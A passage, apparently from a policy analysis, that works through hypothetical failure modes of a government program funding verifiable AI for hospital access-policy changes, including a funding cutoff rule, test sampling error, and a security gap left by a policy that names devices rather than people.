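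The program would most likely fail as an attempt to change AI design. Suppose in month 18 the best team completes 68 percent of requests and the best model on sale completes 51 percent. The program continues but drops the readable models, whose gap with the opaque ones grew from 15 to 22 points as computing increased. In month 33 the best team scores 84 percent and the best model on sale scores 81. The rule applies, and the government saves the £12 million meant for the last two teams. The hospitals buy the commercial model and run it with the program's checker. This helps the hospitals, but the company that made the model has not changed how it trains its models.

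The rule could also stop a program that should continue. With 1,000 requests, chance alone can easily shift the measured gap by about three points in either direction, so a team that was really six points ahead might seem only three ahead and lose its funding. Testing on 4,000 requests would halve this error, and the hospitals have supplied enough requests for that.

A worse failure could come after the purchase. Suppose the access policy lists which devices may open patient records, and staff on one ward share a listed tablet that they rarely lock. A visitor uses it to read the records. The AI drafted every change correctly and the checker accepted only valid proofs, but nobody had written a rule about who was holding the device. The test with ten hidden faults would not have revealed this, because the evaluator could hide only the kinds of fault he had thought of.

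The hospitals would probably suspend the system and go back to changing access by hand. Someone would then have to rewrite the policy, prove that the checker enforces it and persuade the hospitals to try again. The £4 million for maintenance could pay for that work. But if the program manager had left in year three and the engineers had returned to their hospitals, the people rewriting the policy might not know why the first version listed devices instead of people.
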